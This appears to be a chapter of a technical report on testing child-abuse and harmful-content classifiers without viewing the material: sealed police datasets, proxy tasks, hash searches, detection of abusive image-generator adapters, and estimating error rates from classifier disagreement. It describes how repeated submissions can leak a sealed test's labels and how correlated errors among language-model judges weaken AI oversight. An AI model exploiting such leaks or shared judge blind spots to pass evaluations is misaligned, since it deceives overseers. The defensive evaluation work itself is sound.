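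In a sealed test, an authorised body runs the classifier on real material and gives the developer only the scores. In a proxy task, the developer tests on a related problem with lawful data, such as estimating the ages of people in ordinary photographs. In a known-item test, software finds copies of files that experts have confirmed as illegal, and the developer counts how many the classifier flags.

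| Test | What a good score establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | The classifier works on the real material in one collection | Whether that collection resembles current uploads |
| Proxy task | The classifier works on a lawful substitute | Whether it works on the real material |
| Known-item test | The classifier flags files that experts have already found | Whether it flags new ones, and how many harmless files it flags |

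### Who holds the data and what leaves the room

Developers can't download a standard CSAM test set. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how hotlines and police can help them, mainly under American law. Hotlines can give other organisations limited, secure access for building detection tools. Police can train and test classifiers themselves, but may lack money or technical staff. Tests in which the developer never sees the material therefore usually pair a police force or hotline with outside engineers, within the limits of the law on authorised testing, such as Britain's accreditation scheme.

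Rolan, Dalins and Wilson (2022), in *The Data Airlock*, describe such a system in detail. Researchers at Monash University and the Australian Federal Police used it to develop CSAM classifiers. Monash University's *Over-exposed* names Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, as a partner in building it. A job goes through five steps:

1. Police staff go to the data centre and load the labelled images into encrypted storage that the researchers can't reach.
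2. A researcher uploads the classifier's code through a website.
3. Police data scientists read the code, looking for anything that could smuggle images out, and digitally sign the version they approve.
4. A separate server checks the signature, opens the data to that one job with single-use credentials, and runs the code. The researcher can't interact with the job while it runs.
5. The server disconnects the data and deletes its temporary files. Police staff then inspect the results for hidden data before releasing them.

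The signature prevents anyone from swapping the code after the police have read it. The results can include reports, graphs and, because researchers also used the Airlock for training, the trained classifier. A classifier is much riskier to release than a score. Coelho and colleagues warn that attackers can often reconstruct training data from a model, which is one reason to keep models trained on abuse images out of circulation. An organisation that only runs tests can avoid this risk by releasing just a few numbers.

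The first version of the Airlock protected the images but not the classifiers. This was acceptable because the police were going to use the classifiers themselves and trusted the researchers not to pass them on. A company with a proprietary classifier would want it protected too. Rolan and colleagues planned a later version that could compare such products on the same restricted data.

NASK, a Polish research institute, has a simpler arrangement with its own hotline, Dyżurnet, whose experts label images that internet users have reported. For *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (2024), Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut could run classifiers on an isolated server and see aggregate results, but only hotline staff could open the illegal images. The best classifiers correctly classified about 90% of the 7,688 images in the main set as sexually explicit or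 not. Estimating age would require a separate model.

The test was demanding because 1,206 of the 2,770 non-explicit images contained nudity or mild erotica, which made the non-explicit set much harder to classify than a random sample of holiday photographs. Gutfeter and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, many of which showed the same person in different clothes or came from the same video. If such images had appeared in both the training and test data, a classifier could have scored well by recognising people from the training images.

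But the researchers couldn't look at the classifier's mistakes. They assumed some labels were wrong but couldn't find out which. They discovered one fault by running an early version on a public collection of everyday photographs, where it mistook people eating, or holding something near their mouths, for explicit content. Training on more ordinary photographs fixed this. A fault that affected only illegal images would have been much harder to diagnose.

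Hotline staff could open a small random sample of the misclassified images and describe what went wrong. This would expose them to some of the material, but far less than labelling the whole set again. Rolan and colleagues similarly wanted a formal way for researchers to report suspected labelling errors to the police.

Outsiders also need to know what a sealed collection contains before they can interpret a score on it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022) ran software over a Brazilian police dataset to detect objects, estimate how pornographic each image was, and measure brightness and sharpness. They published only aggregate statistics, including an analysis of bias and correlations between these measurements. A developer could use such a description to see whether the images resemble those on a particular platform. Laranjeira and colleagues acknowledge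 that the measurements are noisy. Existing software may also miss the same unusual features that a new classifier misses.

### Reusing old labels

Sealed tests rely on stored labels, as do Pinterest's tests of new models. The labels in the Data Airlock came from police, who had already categorised the images during criminal investigations. The Brazilian dataset contains 836 abuse images. If someone had to view them again for every new classifier, testing 20 classifiers would require 16,720 viewings. With stored labels, nobody has to view them again, and every classifier is tested on the same images, which makes the comparison fairer.

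A test that exposes no reviewer still uses a record of someone's abuse, and that may matter to the people in the images. Monash University's *Handle with care*, which reports on interviews and surveys with survivors of child sexual abuse, calls for reform of how institutions handle this material and for putting survivors' rights and safety at the centre of decisions. The organisation holding the data should at least require a good reason for each test and consult survivors about what counts as a good reason.

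Old labels also become less informative as new kinds of material appear. The Brazilian dataset was already in use by 2019, before AI could generate realistic abuse imagery. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that reports of AI-generated CSAM to the main American clearinghouse rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. A classifier could do well on the old dataset and still miss much of this AI-generated imagery. Police label new images in every investigation anyway, so they could add recent cases each year without anyone having to view more material. They should report scores by year, since the average could stay high even if performance on the newest material declined.

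### How repeated scoring leaks information

A sealed dataset can become less useful even if no image is ever released, because every score reveals something about the labels. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a classifier to be tested on 430 images. Each version is 87% accurate, but the standard error of a score on so few images is about 1.6 percentage points. If the versions made independent errors, the luckiest would score about 91%. A developer who reported only that score would overstate the classifier's accuracy by about four points without having cheated. Versions of the same classifier usually make many of the same mistakes, so the overstatement would be smaller in practice.

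A developer who wanted to learn the labels could do so more directly by submitting two versions of the classifier that differ in their answer for only one image. The change in the score would show which answer was right. The developer could then write the correct answers into the code, image by image, although police staff who read the code might notice.

The organisation running the test can limit the number of submissions and round the scores. An honest developer loses almost no useful information when scores are rounded to the nearest whole percentage point if chance alone can shift them by three points either way. The organisation should also keep a second set of images for a single final test after the developer has chosen a version.

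### Proxy tasks and how to choose them

A developer without access to a sealed dataset can still learn something from lawful data. Coelho and colleagues define a proxy task as a related sub-task of recognising CSAM, ideally combined with the restrictions that police work under, such as few labelled examples and weak computers. Age estimation and nudity detection are the usual choices. Researchers had relied on both for years, and Coelho and colleagues turned the practice into a five-step protocol:

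1. Ask police which features of an image help them recognise abuse, and study what is known about the real data.
2. Define the proxy task precisely, including the public datasets and how to train and score models on them.
3. Measure how well the best existing models do on the task.
4. Design new methods for it.
5. Test the result on real CSAM in partnership with police, and use what they learn to improve the first step.

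In their own trial of the protocol, they classified indoor scenes from a few examples of each kind, because police had told them that the setting matters and because abuse images seldom show public places. A bedroom may be a useful clue, although most photographs of bedrooms are innocent. They trained and compared models on public photographs of rooms, and the police then tested one on the Brazilian dataset. It found 91% of the abuse images, but about four in ten of the images it flagged were not abuse images.

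The first four steps of the protocol can show that a model recognises rooms, but this validates it only on the substitute. A full run ends in a sealed test because only that fifth step can show whether recognising rooms helps to find abuse.

### A combination of proxies on police data

*Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) combined several proxy tasks and tested the result on the same Brazilian dataset. It used seven existing models: one each for nudity, objects, body pose and skin tone, two for scenes, and one for both age and perceived gender. Each model turns an image into numbers, called features. A small final model learned from these features to separate abuse images from the rest.

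Only this final model was trained on sensitive data, in the form of features that police had extracted from the images. The researchers can freely share the seven other models, but not this one. None of the researchers outside the police had access to the images.

The headline result is a balanced accuracy of 91.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless images that the classifier correctly passes, so a program that flagged nothing would score 50%. The 91.9% is the best validation score among all 127 combinations of the seven models, and the best of so many scores is likely to be partly luck. The same combination scored 87.0% on test images that the researchers had set aside. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because the test set contains only about 430 images. The 87.0% is still the better guide to how the classifier would do on similar images.

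The researchers also tested whether a single general-purpose model would do as well. They trained the same kind of final model on features from DINO, which had learned to represent images without being designed for any of these tasks. In repeated tests on different parts of the data, the full set of proxies averaged 90.0% and DINO 87.0%. On the images set aside, the best combination of proxies scored 87.0% and DINO 86.1%. That combination had higher precision than DINO (82.9% against 77.5%) but slightly lower recall (84.0% against 86.5%). The evidence that the proxies are more accurate is fairly weak. Their clearer advantage is that police can see how much nudity, setting or pose contributed to a decision.

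Nudity features alone reached 90.5% on the validation images, 1.4 points below the best combination. The make-up of the dataset helps explain this. Besides the 836 abuse images, it contains 286 images of adult pornography and about 1,000 ordinary images. A program that detected nudity perfectly but couldn't tell a child from an adult would flag all the abuse images and all the adult pornography, and pass everything else. Its recall would be 100% and it would correctly pass 78% of the non-abuse images, giving it a balanced accuracy of 89%.

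On a website full of lawful adult pornography, the same program would flag almost everything. A high score on this dataset therefore doesn't show that a classifier can judge age. The dataset also counts an image as abuse only if the child appears to be 13 or younger, so the score is no evidence that the classifier would catch abuse of older teenagers. Earlier analysis found that the images mostly show lighter-skinned people, which doesn't match the statistics on child sexual abuse in Brazil.

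A police officer who examined how the nudity model grouped the images noticed that it placed young girls in swimwear near adult pornography and boys in swimwear further away. The overall score had not shown this difference. A classifier that relied on the model's features might wrongly flag more family photographs of girls than of boys. This could be measured if the test set included enough beach photographs of both.

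### When success on the proxy doesn't carry over

A developer who uses a proxy task to estimate a classifier's recall has to assume that recall on the proxy is about equal to recall on the real material. To choose between two classifiers, the developer only has to assume that the one that does better on the proxy will also do better on the real material.

At NASK, a developer who had only a lawful test set would have picked the wrong classifier. Gutfeter and colleagues compared a classifier trained on the hotline's images with one trained only on adult pornography and everyday photographs. On a test set of lawful pornography, the classifier trained on lawful data was more accurate (79% against 74%). On the hotline's images, it scored only 71%, while the classifier trained on those images scored 90%.

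Gutfeter and colleagues suspect that the two collections define sexual content differently. Much of the pornography also came from videos, where a single frame may not be explicit even if the scene is. Tests on separate lawful datasets can also miss problems that arise only when children and explicit content appear in the same image. Suppose an age model recognises 95% of children in ordinary portraits and a nudity model recognises 95% of explicit images of adults. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch about 90% of explicit images of children. But abuse images may hide the face, which many age models need. If the age model recognised only 60% of the children in explicit images, the pair would catch 57%. About 10% of the images in the Brazilian dataset have no visible face, and the age model that Ernesto and colleagues used provides no information about them.

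In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) also couldn't use the real material when they studied a way of making image generators safer. As a harmless substitute, they used pictures of children wearing glasses, which, like CSAM, combine a child with a second feature. They acknowledge that abuse images are more complex, that their substitute always includes a face, and that it didn't test body poses. They couldn't check how much these differences matter, because generating CSAM would have been illegal.

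Developers can make a proxy more informative by including the difficulties that police report, such as hidden faces, poor lighting and partial views of bodies. They can also use several different kinds of proxy. If a classifier fails on any of them, the developer has found a weakness worth fixing, but even if it passes them all, the developer can't calculate its error rate on real material without a sealed test.

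### Searching for files that experts have confirmed

Many illegal files circulate for years after police or a hotline has identified them. Software can recognise copies by their hashes, short codes computed from each file. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. Platforms can obtain lists of these hashes and search for matches without holding the original images.

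In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method to search LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. It consists of captions and web addresses for about 5.85 billion images. Downloading suspicious images could have been illegal, so Thiel searched without viewing them. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* describes how he did it. He began with entries that an existing classifier had rated as very likely to be unsafe, and had PhotoDNA check them against known CSAM. He then used numerical descriptions of the images to look for entries that closely resembled the matches, and also used classifiers to find candidates.

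Thiel counted 3,226 entries of suspected CSAM, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is authorised to handle such material, helped verify the entries. Nobody could check some of the other 2,218 because their links no longer worked, so the unconfirmed entries weren't necessarily mistakes.

About one in 5.8 million entries was confirmed as CSAM. Reviewers opening images at random would have had to look at millions to find one, which is impractical. Hashes made the search feasible. The count is a minimum, because the search started from images that a classifier had already flagged as unsafe and could find only known files or images similar to them. Finding no matches would therefore not have proved that the dataset was free of CSAM.

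LAION withdrew the dataset after the report. Creţu and colleagues mention the use of known hashes and keywords to remove CSAM from it. Once every file that matches a list is gone, another search with the same list will find nothing, even if unknown abuse images remain.

### Recall on known and new files

Hash matches can also provide test data for a classifier. When a platform finds a copy of a confirmed file, its system could run the classifier on the copy and record the result before removing the file, where the law allows. If the classifier flags 970 of 1,000 matches, its recall on known files is 97%, and nobody has had to view them. The test cannot measure precision because it includes no harmless files.

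Recall on new files may be much lower. The developer may have trained the classifier on the same files, or on others from the same series, in which case it may recognise a room or a victim. The confirmed files also tend to leave out hard cases, as the Dutch police's verified files do, and won't yet include new styles of abuse imagery.

Suppose 90% of the abuse files that people upload are copies of known files, and the classifier catches 97% of these but only 70% of new files. Its overall recall is then about 94%. But the platform can already remove most of the copies by matching hashes, so it needs the classifier mainly for the new files, and the classifier misses 30% of those.

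A better test would use files that experts confirmed only after the developer had finished training, and would leave out any series that also appeared in the training data, so that the files would be new to the classifier. This still wouldn't include abuse that nobody has discovered, so a platform would also need to sample the items that the classifier doesn't flag.

### Testing image generators without producing images

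Platforms that host AI image generators need to know whether a model can produce CSAM. Testers usually ask a generator for harmful images and examine the results, but in the United States even trying to generate CSAM is illegal. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test harmless substitutes or avoid the subject. They also say that hotlines can't test whether a generator can make CSAM, which leaves the police as the only remaining option.

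Suriyakumar and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether a LoRA adapter had been trained on abuse images, which can be tested without any images. A LoRA adapter is a small file that specialises an image generator, for example in a painter's style or a particular kind of subject. The researchers fed random noise into a generator with the adapter installed and recorded its internal activity, without converting it into a picture. They then trained a simple classifier on these recordings to distinguish between adapters trained on ordinary, adult and abusive material.

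The researchers first tested the method on lawful adapters, training 1,000 on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. The final test used real abusive adapters, which authorised organisations kept throughout. It included 18 for one image generator, 34 for a second and 74 for a third, alongside about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from a public website. The classifier caught every abusive adapter. It wrongly flagged at most about 4% of the others, and under 1% of the ordinary adapters for two of the generators.

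Recall was perfect in these tests, but the samples were small. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the true recall could still be as low as about 85% with 18 adapters, 92% with 34 and 96% with 74. These limits assume that the adapters are independent examples, so the evidence would be weaker if one person had made several of them from the same images. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the groups can be separated, and don't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

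If users uploaded 100,000 lawful adapters, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 1,000 wrong flags, and moderators couldn't check them by generating images. Suriyakumar and colleagues likewise couldn't tell whether the adult adapters their classifier flagged were mistakes or had really been trained on data that included abuse images. The researchers also withheld how the abusive adapters had been verified, to avoid helping offenders. This was sensible, but it means that outsiders can't assess the reference labels.

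Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried an even more restricted approach in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They examined the numbers stored in an adapter without running the generator, and tested only on harmless proxies. Their main set had 957 adapters, including 300 that they trained on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. The others covered subjects such as birds, textures and landscapes.

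The researchers measured performance by AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random adapter from the right group than to one from another group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their classifier scored 0.993 at telling the three age groups apart, compared with 0.967 for the method based on internal activity. They also ran it on 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age, and it didn't confidently assign any of them to an age group. In another test, they trained adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, and the classifier's score for "child" rose steadily with the share of children's faces.

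This is good evidence that an adapter's contents reveal the age of the people in its training images. But an adapter for illustrating children's books might also produce a high score for "child", and the experiments never combined children with sexual content. Africa and colleagues say their results don't guarantee success on abusive adapters. They also found two moderately effective ways of evading detection, and withheld the details.

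The most useful next step would be for the organisations that hold the 126 abusive adapters to run this second classifier on them and publish its recall for each generator. They would also need to test it on lawful adapters trained on ordinary pictures of children, to check that it doesn't flag everything that depicts a child.

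## What disagreement between classifiers shows about their errors

A platform can run a second classifier on every upload without exposing anyone to harmful material. Comparing its answers with the first classifier's gives some information about both error rates before anyone looks at an item.

### What follows without assumptions

Disagreement between two classifiers sets a minimum on their combined errors, as it did for the Dutch police reviewers. When one yes/no classifier flags an item and another passes it, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of items on which they disagree.

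Suppose the platform with 10 million uploads runs classifier B alongside its existing classifier, A, and they disagree on 9,200 uploads. At least one classifier is wrong about each of these uploads, so together they have made at least 9,200 mistakes, and at least one of them has made 4,600 or more. This holds however the two classifiers were built.

The exact relation is

e_A + e_B = D + 2S

where e_A and e_B are the error rates, D is the share of items on which the classifiers disagree, and S is the share on which both are wrong. The platform can observe D but not S. In this example each classifier actually makes 10,490 mistakes, or 20,980 in total, because both are wrong on the same 5,890 uploads. The guaranteed minimum of 9,200 is less than half of the true total.

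B's error rate also has the same kind of upper and lower limits as that of a classifier scored against imperfect labels. If a sampling audit shows that A makes 10,490 mistakes, B must make between 1,290 and 19,690.

Agreement between two classifiers does not guarantee that either is correct. If neither has learned a particular language, both may miss every threat written in it and so agree perfectly on those posts.

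Contradictions can reveal some errors that models share, even when the models agree with each other. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked language models separately about a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both statements, we can tell that they share an error without knowing which statement is true. A platform could ask two models whether a video breaks its rule on violence and, in a separate request, whether the video complies with it.

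Suppose two models are asked about 100 pairs of contradictory statements, one true and one false, and both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs. If both also accept the true statement in six of those pairs, their contradictions reveal a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model answered consistently, so the outputs alone can't reveal the shared error. In tests on 15 models, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. The method works worst on models trained to be consistent, because they can be wrong without contradicting themselves.

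### Scoring three classifiers without labels

With three classifiers and some further assumptions, an auditor can estimate each one's accuracy from agreement rates alone. The simplest assumptions are that the classifiers' errors are independent and that each classifier is equally likely to be wrong on harmful and harmless items. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) calls this the "one coin" model.

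Call the classifiers X, Y and Z, and their accuracies a_X, a_Y and a_Z. X and Y agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement(X, Y) = a_X a_Y + (1 − a_X)(1 − a_Y)

Let s = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Substituting a = (1 + s)/2 simplifies the equation to

2 × agreement(X, Y) − 1 = s_X s_Y

The three pairs of classifiers give three such products. Multiplying the two that contain s_X and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves s_X squared:

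s_X² = (s_X s_Y)(s_X s_Z) / (s_Y s_Z)

Suppose X and Y agree on 82% of items, X and Z on 74%, and Y and Z on 68%. The products are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.36.

- s_X = √(0.64 × 0.48 / 0.36) = 0.92, so X is about 96% accurate.
- s_Y = √(0.64 × 0.36 / 0.48) = 0.69, so Y is about 85% accurate.
- s_Z = √(0.48 × 0.36 / 0.64) = 0.52, so Z is about 76% accurate.

A square root can also be negative, which here gives accuracies of 4%, 15% and 24%. These would produce the same agreement rates, because if all three classifiers reversed every answer, they would agree exactly as often as before. The auditor therefore has to assume that the classifiers do better than chance. Knowing this about one of them is enough here, because all three products are positive, so the three values of s must have the same sign.

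This version is of little use for a platform's uploads because it estimates only accuracy, which hardly depends on recall when few uploads are harmful.

The assumption that classifiers err equally often on harmful and harmless items also affects whether their errors can be treated as independent overall. If three classifiers all make more mistakes on harmful items, they will be wrong together more often than their overall error rates imply, even if their errors are independent within each group, because their mistakes cluster on the harmful items. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier work for overlooking this when applying agreement equations to independent classifiers.

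### Separate error rates for harmful and harmless items

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with a similar problem in medical records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their method gives each observer separate error rates for each true answer. For yes/no classifiers, let θ be the prevalence and x₁, x₂ and x₃ the answers that three classifiers give for an item. The model is

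P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = θ × P(x₁|harmful) P(x₂|harmful) P(x₃|harmful) + (1 − θ) × P(x₁|harmless) P(x₂|harmless) P(x₃|harmless)

The multiplication relies on conditional independence, which means that once the true label is fixed, one classifier's answer gives no further information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this as the model's key assumption.

The software finds the unknown quantities by repeated guessing:

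1. It starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority answer.
2. It uses these labels to estimate the prevalence and each classifier's recall and false positive rate.
3. It uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The data must contain at least as many independent frequencies as there are unknowns. Three classifiers can produce eight combinations of answers. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: three recalls, three false positive rates and the prevalence.

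| Set-up | Unknown quantities | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Three classifiers, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two classifiers, two populations | 6 | 6 |

Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) build on a theorem about three-way tables to show when such models have one. Three conditionally independent classifiers are enough, except in special cases, such as when one of them flags harmful and harmless items equally often. Even then, swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" gives a second solution that fits equally well, so the auditor has to assume that the classifiers do better than chance.

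Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to manage with two tests by applying them to two populations. In a population with prevalence θ, the share of people who test positive on both is

θ r₁ r₂ + (1 − θ) f₁ f₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' recalls and f₁ and f₂ their false positive rates. A unique answer requires different prevalences in the two populations, the same error rates in both, conditionally independent errors, and tests that do better than chance.

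Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium study, and the tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match is encouraging, especially since both were skin tests and Hui and Walter expected independent errors to be most plausible for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

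A platform could use ordinary uploads as one population and uploads from accounts that users have reported as the other. The prevalence of harmful material would differ between the two, but the classifiers' error rates might differ too. Harmless uploads from reported accounts may look more like harmful ones, so the classifiers would wrongly flag a larger share of them.

The method also needs a lot of data when false positives are rare. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that 50,000 samples would estimate a specificity of 99.9% to within about 0.4 percentage points. Classifier A has a false positive rate of 0.1%, but an estimate with that margin of error couldn't rule out a rate of 0.5%, at which its precision would be 16% instead of 49%. A platform can reduce this random error by running its classifiers on millions of items, but more data wouldn't correct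 a false assumption.

### When classifiers make the same mistakes

Suppose a developer uses two copies of one model as X and Y, and an unrelated classifier as Z. All three are 80% accurate. X and Y agree on every item, and each agrees with Z on 68% of items. The one-coin formula then puts the accuracy of the two copies at 100% and that of Z at 68%.

Partly overlapping errors cause a smaller distortion of the same kind. Error correlation is 0 when two classifiers' errors are independent and 1 when they are wrong on the same items. If three classifiers are all 90% accurate and the errors of X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, X and Y will appear 95% accurate and Z 85%. A developer who kept the two that appeared more accurate would discard Z, the only classifier whose errors are independent of the others'.

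Relaxing the assumption that classifiers err independently quickly produces too many unknowns. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) notes that 13 classifiers have 8,191 separate and joint error rates if any group of them may err together. It assumes independence, which leaves 13 error rates, one for each classifier.

Correlated errors are also hard to detect without labels. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, with 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings. The model that assumed independence typically overestimated the recall of the correlated tests by about 9 percentage points. Standard checks identified the correlated pair in only 10%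 to 12% of the datasets and wrongly identified the other two tests in 50% to 65%. With only three classifiers, estimating the seven unknowns requires all seven frequencies, so no information remains for a check.

Accuracy estimates made without labels can still be useful. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combined agreement between classifiers with logical constraints, such as categories that exclude each other, and came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four real datasets. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that wrongly assuming tests err independently is still much better than treating one imperfect test as always right. But an auditor who has only the classifiers' outputs can't know whether a particular estimate is accurate.

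### How correlated the errors of language models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which introduced a measure called CAPA. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa (κ), but its expected agreement is the level that two independent models with the same accuracies would produce.

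Two yes/no classifiers that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of items if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

For multiple-choice questions, CAPA also accounts for how confident the models are. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same answer if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Models that pick different wrong answers therefore count as disagreeing. Expected agreement assumes that each model spreads its probability for wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

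Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models had higher κ, meaning their mistakes were more alike even after adjusting for accuracy.

This similarity also affected how models graded each other. One Qwen model, acting as a judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes were similar to the judge's received higher grades, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

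Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same developer overlapped more, as did more accurate models. These percentages don't apply to yes/no classifiers, because two that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure for them is how often they are wrong on the same items.

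Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

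k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong for 9.1% of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong for about 0.02%. Some of these items may have had no clear answer, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a dataset about AI safety, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60, so the votes of three models from three companies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

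None of these studies tested classifiers of abuse images or violent video. Image classifiers from different companies might make more independent errors if they were trained on different private collections, or they might share errors if they all learned from the same police hash lists. An auditor shouldn't assume independence until someone measures it.

### What lowers the correlation

Two studies found little benefit from using models from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between those from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference, 0.26 for different companies and 0.36 for the same company, when they read judgments from the models' internal activity. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different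 companies (8.9%) than for pairs from the same company (9.8%), and another way of reading the same activity showed no improvement. How often models share errors depends on their accuracy as well as on how correlated their errors are.

Changing the instructions had almost no effect in Kohli's tests, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Asking one model repeatedly is no better. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers at a time to hard science questions. In one comparison, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those were wrong.

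When Hossain and colleagues added five small, weaker models to a group of six leading ones, the average correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.19. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 67% to 71% on the safety dataset, but on the other dataset the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies. A weak model disagrees with a strong one mostly because of its own mistakes, so people reviewing the disagreements would spend much of their time finding those mistakes.

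Giving the classifiers different evidence, as with Hui and Walter's X-ray and blood test, may be more promising. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, but both kinds read the same text. A platform could compare a classifier that uses only a video's images with one that uses only its sound, or only the pattern of accounts sharing it. All of them might still miss a silent recording that a new account posts in a private group.

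### Finding shared errors with a few labels

With labelled items, an auditor can count how often two classifiers are wrong together. If A and B each miss 5% of harmful items, each would miss about 10 of 200 labelled harmful items. They would share fewer than one miss on average if their errors were independent, but about six if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. That difference is large enough to detect, and if police or moderators have already labelled the 200 items, nobody has to view more harmful material for the test.

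Kohli's estimate of the number of effective votes settled after about 200 labelled items, but the judges in that study were wrong on roughly a third of them. For classifiers that rarely make mistakes, 200 random uploads would contain almost no errors to compare. The labelled set therefore has to include enough of the kinds of items that classifiers get wrong.

The reference labels must also be free of the errors the auditor is looking for. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who built the reference set share the AI judges' biases, the resulting errors can go unnoticed. When the task is to judge age, photographs of people whose ages are documented avoid this problem.

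### Choosing which items people view

Disagreement can also help an auditor choose which items to show to people. Gorbett and colleagues give the share of items on which two classifiers are both wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on a given kind of item and ρ is the error correlation. Suppose A and B both have a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56 on harmful and on harmless uploads. This produces the 9,200 disagreements from the start of the section:

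| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 9,291 | 5,599 |
| Only A flags | 209 | 4,391 |
| Only B flags | 209 | 4,391 |
| Both pass | 291 | 9,975,619 |

Checking the uploads that only classifier B flags is an efficient way to collect examples of what classifier A gets wrong. A misses 500 harmful uploads, and 209 of them are among the 4,600 uploads that only B flags. Reviewers who check those 4,600 will find one miss in every 22 views, compared with one in 20,000 if they search at random among everything A passed. The full check takes about 26 hours and exposes reviewers to harmful material 209 times.

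Disagreement doesn't reveal the other 291 misses, because both classifiers passed those items. If the errors had been independent, only 25 misses would have remained hidden. Similarly, in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, disagreement revealed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

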